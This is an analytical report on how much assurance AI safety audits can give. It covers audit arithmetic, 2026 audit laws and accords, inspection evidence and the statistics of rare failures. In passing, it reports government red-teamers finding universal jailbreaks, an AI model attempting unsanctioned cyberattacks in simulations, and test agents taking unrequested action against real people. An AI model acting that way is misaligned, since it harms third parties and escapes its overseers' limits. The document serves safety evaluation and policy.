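# The limits of safety audits: residual risk, false assurance and access to evidence

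## What a safety audit is and what it promises

A safety audit is a systematic examination of evidence by an independent party to determine whether a system or company meets stated safety claims or standards. Makers of consumer products and food suppliers have long undergone such audits, and financial auditors do comparable work on company accounts. Safety audits are newer to AI developers. As of December 2026, six large AI companies are choosing outside auditors under a voluntary agreement with the White House. Illinois has passed a law that requires yearly audits of developers of the most capable models, and a bill in the US Congress would create a similar requirement nationwide.

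Audits exist because the people who depend on a product usually cannot check it themselves. A hospital that buys an AI system cannot look through the developer's internal test results, and neither can the hospital's insurer. Much of that material is confidential for good reason, and most outsiders could not interpret it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that publishing more information cannot by itself create well-founded trust in "frontier" systems, which it defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Outsiders also need independent experts to examine the confidential material and report on it.

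### The parts of an audit

The auditee is the company or body being audited. The auditor tests either a claim the auditee has made about itself or whether it meets a standard someone else has written. This requires evidence, such as records, test results, interviews with staff and experiments on the system. The auditor draws a conclusion from this evidence, and people who never saw the evidence act on that conclusion. Assurance is the justified confidence the audit gives them. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the auditee has passed the audit and acted on its findings.

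Evaluations, inspections and certification are often called audits, but they are different activities. Suppose a developer states that its model refuses to help users make a nerve agent. An evaluation tests this claim directly. Someone, often the developer's own staff, sends the model a few thousand requests and counts the refusals. An auditor may repeat that evaluation, but also asks whether the developer ran the tests it reported, whether it ran them on the same model it later released, who read the results, and whether that person could have stopped the release. In an inspection, which is usually official, an inspector with a legal power of entry looks at a site or a product on a given day and records breaches of the rules. Certification follows an audit or test. A certifying body declares that a product or a management system meets a standard, normally for a fixed term, and its certificate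 can be no more reliable than the audit or test it is based on.

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" in the wide sense. Their auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally, and because a good result for one component may reveal little about the rest.

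### Reasonable and absolute assurance

Financial auditing has the most developed account of how much confidence an audit can give. An auditor who approves a company's accounts offers reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, meaning no error large enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on them. Auditing standards describe this assurance as high but not absolute. The auditor cannot be certain because she checks only a sample of transactions, and many of the figures are estimates. Managers who collude or forge documents can also defeat procedures that would have caught an honest mistake.

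Auditors plan their work around a simple product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks let it through, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. An auditor who puts inherent risk at 50 per cent and control risk at 40 per cent expects a material error to get past the company's checks in one case out of five. To keep audit risk to 5 per cent, she can miss no more than a quarter of those errors (0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25). If the company's checks were worse, she would have to test more.

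The percentages in such a calculation are professional judgements that draw on long experience of how accounts go wrong. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI, so it is hard to put a number on reasonable assurance about a model.

### An early blueprint for AI

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues modelled AI audits on financial auditing. The group included engineers from NASA, an insurance specialist from Swiss Re and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. They focused on automated systems whose failures can injure or ruin people, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and trading software. Dozens of organisations had already published ethical principles for AI. Falco and colleagues thought these principles worthy but of little practical help to people who design or run systems, so they looked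 for something an outsider could enforce.

Under their scheme, a developer would assess a system's risks before it goes into service and record how it has reduced them. Once in service, the system would keep an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a failure or a near miss. The system would also have to follow the rules of each place and sector in which it operates. A robot in an assisted-living home, for example, may be subject to both a city's privacy requirements and health regulation.

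The auditor would work through a list of rules and mark each one compliant or non-compliant. Stakeholders would draw these rules from existing laws, guidelines and best practices. Falco and colleagues expected insurers, courts and government agencies to put pressure on companies. An insurer could demand risk assessments and logs before it covers a system. A court could treat an independent audit as part of the care it expects of a responsible company, and a regulator could fine a company that does not comply or shut it down.

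In return, the scheme would protect companies' intellectual property from "excess transparency", since the auditor would see details that the public would not. Falco and colleagues also write of "protecting society with a liability shield from the independent auditor", but do not explain whom the shield would cover, or against what. Elsewhere they suggest that courts could support no-fault compensation for victims, similar to workers' compensation, so that developers could learn from the mistakes recorded in an audit and have less reason to hide them for fear of litigation.

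Comparing AI audits with financial audits makes AI audits look more standardized than they are. Falco and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission made listed companies adopt a common set of accounting principles within 18 months of their introduction in 1973. Financial auditors therefore had one set of rules. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote in its October 2026 article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that only one framework for managing AI risk is generally recognized. That framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and is voluntary. Falco and colleagues also concede that the range of situations an automated system may face is often poorly defined, which makes pass-or-fail rules a poor fit.

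Falco and colleagues write that people trust audited financial reports except in cases of malfeasance, such as that of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its books. That is a large exception, because outsiders most need protection from dishonest auditees. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits on four levels of assurance, think that only an audit at the highest level could rule out material deception by the auditee, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

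### Audit duties in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are effective. The reports go to an independent committee of the board, which must ensure that the company fixes the problems they reveal.

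The accord's wording leaves some doubt about what auditors are to test. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a different and harder task than checking controls, because a model may still misbehave when every control runs as planned.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review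 compliance. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the company has the standards they would presumably test it against, and the timetable sets no deadline for them to finish.

None of this has legal force. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described the accord as nonbinding. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

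Illinois has gone further than the White House by requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. The Transparency Coalition reports that the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), also sets rules on access, retention and the publication of results. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require such audits. Developers there must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it, and must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind the law is that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure and does not require a yearly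 audit.

California has begun to prepare for a market in audits. Under SB 813, a 2026 law, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for audit organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register and forbids anyone not listed on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

A federal statute could displace much of this. The FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It remains a proposal. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and that none had yet reached the House floor. OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act the same week,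 the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate duties. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor's report would cover any material deviations and the state of the company's internal controls, and the company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation. This organisation would judge whether the framework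 and safeguards are adequate, and would report simultaneously to the government and the company at least every six months.

The second duty matters because a company with a poor framework can pass a compliance audit by following it. Only the licensed verifier has to assess whether the framework is good. Even then, the bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with very large expected benefits could therefore satisfy the verifier while a good deal of catastrophic risk remains. The verifier does have a reason to be strict, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and could attribute the failure to the developer's inaction.

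The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new obligations on third-party auditing, transparency and incident reporting in this field. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of the laws the clause targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the federal audit would probably replace the Illinois one.

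The European Union relies on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risk. They may skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The chapter calls for outside assurance of a company's wider risk management only where appropriate.

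Readers of these audit reports need to ask how much risk remains in a system or company that has passed. The answer depends partly on what the auditor could see and what the company, the law or a contract kept out of view. Readers may also conclude too much from a pass, since the public tends to expect more of an audit than auditors promise.

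## How far audits and inspections reduce harm

The risk that remains after an audit depends on how much the audit removed. Audits lower risk in four ways: companies clean up before the auditor arrives, auditors find flaws, companies fix those flaws, and the lessons spread to other companies.

The expectation of an inspection can lead organizations to fix problems even if nobody visits. A factory manager who thinks an inspector may come replaces a missing machine guard, and a developer that expects an auditor may finally write down who has the authority to stop a release. The effect is only as strong as their belief that someone will come and that a bad result will hurt them.

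The share of flaws removed through an audit is the share it finds multiplied by the share of those that the company repairs. If the audit's miss rate (the share of real flaws it fails to find) is 40 per cent and the company repairs 80 per cent of the flaws reported to it, 48 per cent are removed (0.6 × 0.8). The danger may fall by much more or much less than that, because a few flaws can account for most of it. Both shares can also be much lower than in this example. Auditors may under-report when the auditee pays them, as pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did, and a company may fail to act on an accurate report.

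Lessons from an audit spread when the auditor publishes a finding, uses it in work for the next client, or passes it to the people who write standards. This could matter a good deal for frontier AI, because a few companies build similar models and a weakness in one may well exist in the others.

### Workplace inspections

The best measurements come from workplace safety, where governments sometimes choose at random whom to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson's *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected establishments in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have visited but did not. Inspected establishments had a 9.4 per cent decline in injury rates relative to the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent) and a 26 per cent reduction in injury costs (8.3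 to 51.3 per cent). The study found no evidence that inspections harmed the firms' employment, sales, credit ratings or survival.

Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, so inspected firms would look more dangerous than others even if every inspection helped. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the California study, the researchers knew which firms had been randomly selected for inspection but not which firms had been in the selection pool. They therefore built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region, each with a single site, at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. They then compared how workers' compensation claims changed in each group between 1996 and 2006. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which supports the comparison, but the department still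 rated the causal evidence as moderate.

Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, a claim that extends the result well beyond 409 firms in one state. The same three researchers later ran a much larger test with a true lottery. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the work, summarises it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The sample was 13,251 hazardous workplaces subject to a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Being drawn led to 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept someone off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the workplaces drawn, and in those they inspected the reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 for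 each such injury avoided.

If the 4 per cent reduction is real, inspections are a cheap way to prevent injuries. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in a hundred. Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. It also considers the 4 per cent estimate conservative, because within the next three years inspectors visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that had not been selected. This trial was larger and better designed than the California study and found a smaller reduction, though the two measured injuries differently, since the California study included every compensation claim. On either estimate, more than 90 per cent of the injuries still happened.

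These figures may understate how much harm an inspection regime as a whole prevents. Every employer in a lottery knows it might be inspected, so any cleaning up in advance happens in both groups and doesn't affect the comparison. If inspected firms pass on what they learn to their neighbours, that also reduces the measured difference. On the other hand, these inspectors were enforcing the law and looking for familiar hazards. The auditors AI companies are hiring under the White House accord cannot fine anyone, and much of what they are looking for is new.

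### Airlines inside and outside a safety audit

Aviation has a voluntary safety audit, and there are public accident records both for airlines that have passed it and for those that have not. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) and keeps a registry of airlines that have passed. For 2025, IATA (2026) reports 0.98 accidents per million flights for airlines on the registry and 2.55 for the rest. In the executive summary of its safety report, IATA says the figures highlight "the effectiveness of global safety frameworks", including IOSA.

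The figures cannot carry that conclusion, because airlines select themselves into the registry. A carrier with money, experienced managers and a competent national regulator is more likely to seek the audit and more likely to pass it, and it would probably have fewer accidents without it. A registry can sort safe airlines from dangerous ones without making any of them safer. Such sorting is useful to a passenger, though it does not lower the total number of crashes. (Selection can also run the other way, when the least trustworthy companies are the keenest to obtain a certificate.)

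The two groups also do different kinds of flying. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), registered airlines fly mostly jets, while the others fly mainly turboprops, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets in 2025. Accident rates also vary by region. African carriers had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian carriers 0.16, and auditing an airline does not improve the runways it uses. Aircraft type does not seem to explain everything, since IATA's own members, nearly all of them audited, had 1.08 turboprop accidents per million flights against 4.08 for the whole industry, although the industry figure is based on only 15 accidents.

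The comparison can change sharply from year to year because the numbers are small. IATA also calculates a fatality risk, which measures exposure to a crash that nobody survives. For unregistered airlines, it was 0.00 per million flights in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025. Based on 2024 alone, audited airlines would have seemed more dangerous.

A better study would follow each airline before and after it joined the registry and compare it with similar airlines that joined later. It would take many years, because at 0.98 accidents per million flights, an airline that makes 100,000 flights a year has an accident about once a decade.

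### Flaws that outside testers found in AI systems

For AI, the evidence consists of individual cases, mostly from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their work is closer to evaluation than to a full audit, but outsiders have found flaws through it and companies have fixed them.

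The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. Before its release in July 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop it from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Over four rounds of testing and repair, AISI found seven universal attacks, each a single method that defeats a safeguard across many forbidden requests. OpenAI states in the product's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that it patched all seven and would give AISI the updated system for further testing. OpenAI also recruited 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who made 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and for each one OpenAI either patched the problem before release or decided on review that the content was allowed.

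This work continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August, which led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and filter training. AISI had help that a real attacker would lack, including unreleased prototypes and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. By the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

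Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. One of their attacks led the company to redesign the safeguards instead of fixing only the flaw it exposed, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A redesign probably improves safety more than a patch, because it can block attacks that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic writes that testers found weaknesses both before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but does not say which ones were found before release. UK AISI welcomed both companies' accounts, but the details of the fixes come from the companies.

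Some flaws reach the public before testers find them. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found two security flaws only in later work, which included attacks on the released product. It at first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day after CAISI reported it.

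The cases from 2026 are less clear-cut. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal attack on GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. In July, AISI again found attacks within hours, this time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company had worked to reproduce and mitigate those specific attacks by launch, and that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Fixing the weaknesses that testers report is worthwhile, but when testers can find new ones within hours, many probably remain.

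Outside testing can also contradict the developer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reported that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises more often than Sol did. AISI had run these tests before the release, with the filters that should block such activity switched off. Both results may be correct, since the two organisations tested different situations, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's overview would not have known about AISI's finding.

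These audits and inspections depend on companies agreeing to take part. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had declined to give the UK's AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from AISI. In the United States, access has widened. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI will test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release.

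Outside testing can itself cause harm, which should be subtracted from any estimate of the harm it prevents. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute reported the incident in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

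There is less evidence that companies learn from each other. OpenAI retested Astra against attacks from earlier testing periods, but this is an example of learning within one company. Anthropic built a filter for nuclear misuse with a US government agency and promised, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Other developers would still have to adopt that approach.

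### What a study of AI audits would need

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incident rates in audited and unaudited AI systems. Brundage and colleagues expect well-run audits to improve safety, and want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the number and quality of audits. Those assessments would be useful, but even a thorough audit may not prevent many incidents.

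A study of whether AI audits reduce harm would first need a count of incidents that does not depend on the audit. Audited companies may look harder for incidents and report more of them, which would make audits seem harmful. The California study avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims, which workers file whether or not an inspector has visited. Insurance claims or mandatory incident reports could serve the same purpose for AI.

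The count also needs a denominator, such as conversations or hours of work by AI agents. Developers can already estimate similar rates. For example, OpenAI estimated before launch that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its policy on harassment. A study would still have to establish how often such violations lead to injury.

Researchers need many incidents to detect a small effect from audits. Suppose an audited and an unaudited group of systems get equal use, and their incidents are independent of one another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent reduction in incidents, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 1,500 incidents in the unaudited group. For a 50 per cent reduction, they would need about 50. They could collect that many incidents for data leaks or harmful medical advice, but not for catastrophes.

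The hardest part of measuring whether audits reduce harm is finding a fair comparison group. There are only a few frontier developers, and if all of them hire auditors, no unaudited developers will be left to compare them with. Researchers could randomise the timing or depth of audits across products. They could also study the thousands of hospitals, banks and employers that use AI systems. A regulator with too few auditors to visit them all could choose at random which ones to audit, as the federal workplace inspectors did, and keep the full list of organisations it chose from.

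## Why a clean result still leaves risk: the arithmetic of rare failures

Rare failures make it hard to measure what audits achieve, both across an industry and within a single audit. Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. A perfectly safe model would produce this result, but so would many models that fail only occasionally. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out.

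### What a run of clean tests rules out

Let p be the chance that the system fails any one test, and suppose the tests are independent of one another. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, and statisticians usually stop believing in a rate once it would give the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

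p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a series of operations without a complication. They said it holds for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk is below about 3 per cent.

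For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 failures in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, and their uses resemble the tests, a system at that limit would fail 30,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero. But a system with a lower failure rate can still pass the tests and do a lot of harm. A system that fails 7 times in 100,000 has an even chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail 7,000 times a day. One that fails once in a million would pass 99 times out of 100 and fail 100 times a day.

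An auditor needs about 3 million clean tests to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. If one of the 3 million tests fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6 in a million, and the auditor needs about 1.7 million more tests without a failure to bring it back down to one in a million.

Running 3 million tests on a chatbot is not especially hard. At 100 million uses a day, the public uses it that many times in 43 minutes. Reading the results is harder, because a person who spent one minute on each output would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. Auditors therefore leave most of the reading to software, which also makes mistakes.

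The rule can also overstate risk. An auditor who runs 10,000 clean tests on each of ten hazards might add the ten limits and report a combined rate of up to 30 in 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining limits this way compounds the pessimism in each one. The chance that all 100,000 tests come out clean depends on the sum of the ten failure rates, so the 95 per cent limit on that sum is still about 3 in 10,000.

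### Systems that must almost never fail

Self-driving cars show how quickly the required testing grows. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety against each of these rates.

| What the test is to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
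|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. The mileages in the other rows are larger because they allow for cars that sometimes kill people. To estimate a rate to within 20 per cent, researchers must observe about 96 deaths, which take longer to accumulate the safer the car is. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to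 safety" and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulations and other methods.

The waiting times depend on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks and 11 billion in about five years. But a company with 10,000 driverless cars on public roads has in effect already released them, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release.

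Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anybody could show that a complex program meets such a target. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the program run without a failure for a time t₀. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the chance that the program runs for a further time t without failing:

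chance of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the observer can give only even odds that the program will survive another 1,000. To give even odds that it will survive a billion hours, the observer would need a billion clean hours, which is about 114,000 years on one machine.

Someone who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe this before the test begins, so the test adds very little.

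Littlewood and Strigini examined where a belief in ultra-high reliability might come from. One source is the developer's record. If all of the last n products made with some method turned out to be safe, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one is safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent. This assumes the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model built to do things earlier models could not. Another source is mathematical proof, but a proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not dramatically. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody at the time could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, and the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty, according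 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In test data from one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. An auditor who reports a failure and receives a patched model should therefore be cautious about treating clean tests from before the patch as evidence that the patched model is safe. An outside tester may not get a working copy of the patched version, as the UK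 AI Security Institute found with GPT-5.5.

This argument matters most for catastrophes. Testers don't need a billion failure-free hours to measure how often a chatbot insults people, and ordinary testing works well for a harm that happens once in 10,000 uses. But it helps little with a failure that must not happen even once in years of use by millions of people.

### The chance that a passed system is flawed

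Counting clean miles or hours leaves out everything else people know about a system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, describes later work that revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem for this reason. Developers take many precautions when building a driverless car, so the researchers asked how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had, and strong claims were still hard to prove. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that analysts who use the 95 per cent limit to be on the safe side can make bad decisions, and would do better to state what is already known and update it.

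A simple example shows how this works for an audit. Of 1,000 AI systems, 200 have a serious flaw. The audit misses 30 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. It catches 140 of the flawed systems and passes the other 60, along with all 800 sound ones. Of the 860 systems that pass, 60 are flawed, or 7 per cent. If b is the share of systems that were flawed to begin with and m is the miss rate, then

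chance of a flaw after a pass = bm / (bm + 1 − b)

Passing the audit cuts the chance of a serious flaw from 20 per cent to 7 per cent, a useful reduction. But the result depends heavily on b. If half of the systems had been flawed, 23 per cent of those that passed would be flawed. If only 5 per cent had been, the figure would be 1.6 per cent. The same audit therefore supports different conclusions in a mature industry and in a new one. Nobody knows b for frontier AI, and it probably varies by type of flaw. It seems to be high for safeguards against misuse, given that government testers have broken recent ones within hours.

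A second audit reduces the risk only if it catches flaws that the first one missed. If it also misses 30 per cent of flaws, independently of the first, it passes 18 of the 60 remaining flawed systems, and the share of flawed systems among those that pass falls from 7 per cent to 2.2 per cent (18 of 818). If it misses exactly the same flaws as the first, all 60 pass again and the share stays at 7 per cent.

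Real pairs of audits fall somewhere in between, and auditors who never speak to each other can still miss the same things. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this effect in software, where engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program so that one version can cover for another's mistakes. In experiments this made the combined system more reliable, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and the next version is more likely to fail on it too. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence of some gain but no agreement about how much.

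The same thing happens with flaws. Suppose half of them are easy to find, with a miss rate of 5 per cent, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 55 per cent. Each auditor still misses 30 per cent overall. But two auditors working separately both miss about 15 per cent of the flaws, not the 9 per cent we get by multiplying their overall miss rates. As a result, 3.7 per cent of the systems that pass both audits are flawed, rather than 2.2 per cent. A second auditor therefore adds more by using different methods and evidence than by rerunning the same public benchmarks.

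### Why the formulas are too optimistic

Both calculations assume that the tests resemble future use, but some users deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail. Anyone who finds one can use it at will and pass it on to others. Even an unskilled user can keep trying. If a model fails on 3 in 10,000 attempts, a rate that 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out, a person who tries 10,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

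Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put each of 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times, with no tricks to get round the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent. Rewording a request could also raise the risk. Llama's chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in 8 million. When another AI rephrased the question 25 times without trying to break the safeguards, the most successful version got a harmful answer 28 per cent of the time.

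The tests in an audit are also rarely independent. Auditors often write a few hundred scenarios and use software to produce variations on them. Suppose 10,000 test prompts are variations on 100 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The auditor then has only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent, rather than the 0.03 per cent that 10,000 independent tests would give. Because rewording a prompt can change the result so much, variations on an idea don't always give the same result, and the effective number of independent tests is somewhere between 100 and 10,000. If an audit report states only the total number of prompts, readers can't tell where in that range it falls.

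Even a careful audit misses every hazard that is not on its list. If a quarter of serious flaws are of kinds that the auditor does not test for, the overall miss rate in the earlier example rises from 30 to 47.5 per cent, and 10.6 per cent of the systems that pass are flawed. A second audit that uses the same list but is otherwise independent reduces that share only to 7.4 per cent. Researchers have begun to measure such gaps. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) estimates how much of the unsafe behaviour of AI agents, which act through software tools, falls outside the rules that existing safety benchmarks cover.

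Some test runs look clean only because the agent never got far enough to do harm. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), which tested AI agents on realistic office and web tasks, about 35 to 49 per cent of tasks failed before the agent could do anything unsafe, usually because it could not navigate a website or log in. If 40 per cent of an auditor's 10,000 clean runs ended that way, only 6,000 count as evidence of safety, and the limit is 5 in 10,000 instead of 3. A more capable model might get past the login page and do harm. An auditor who counts only completed violations may also overlook failed attempts. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one condition Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82 per cent of cases and succeeded in 41 per cent.

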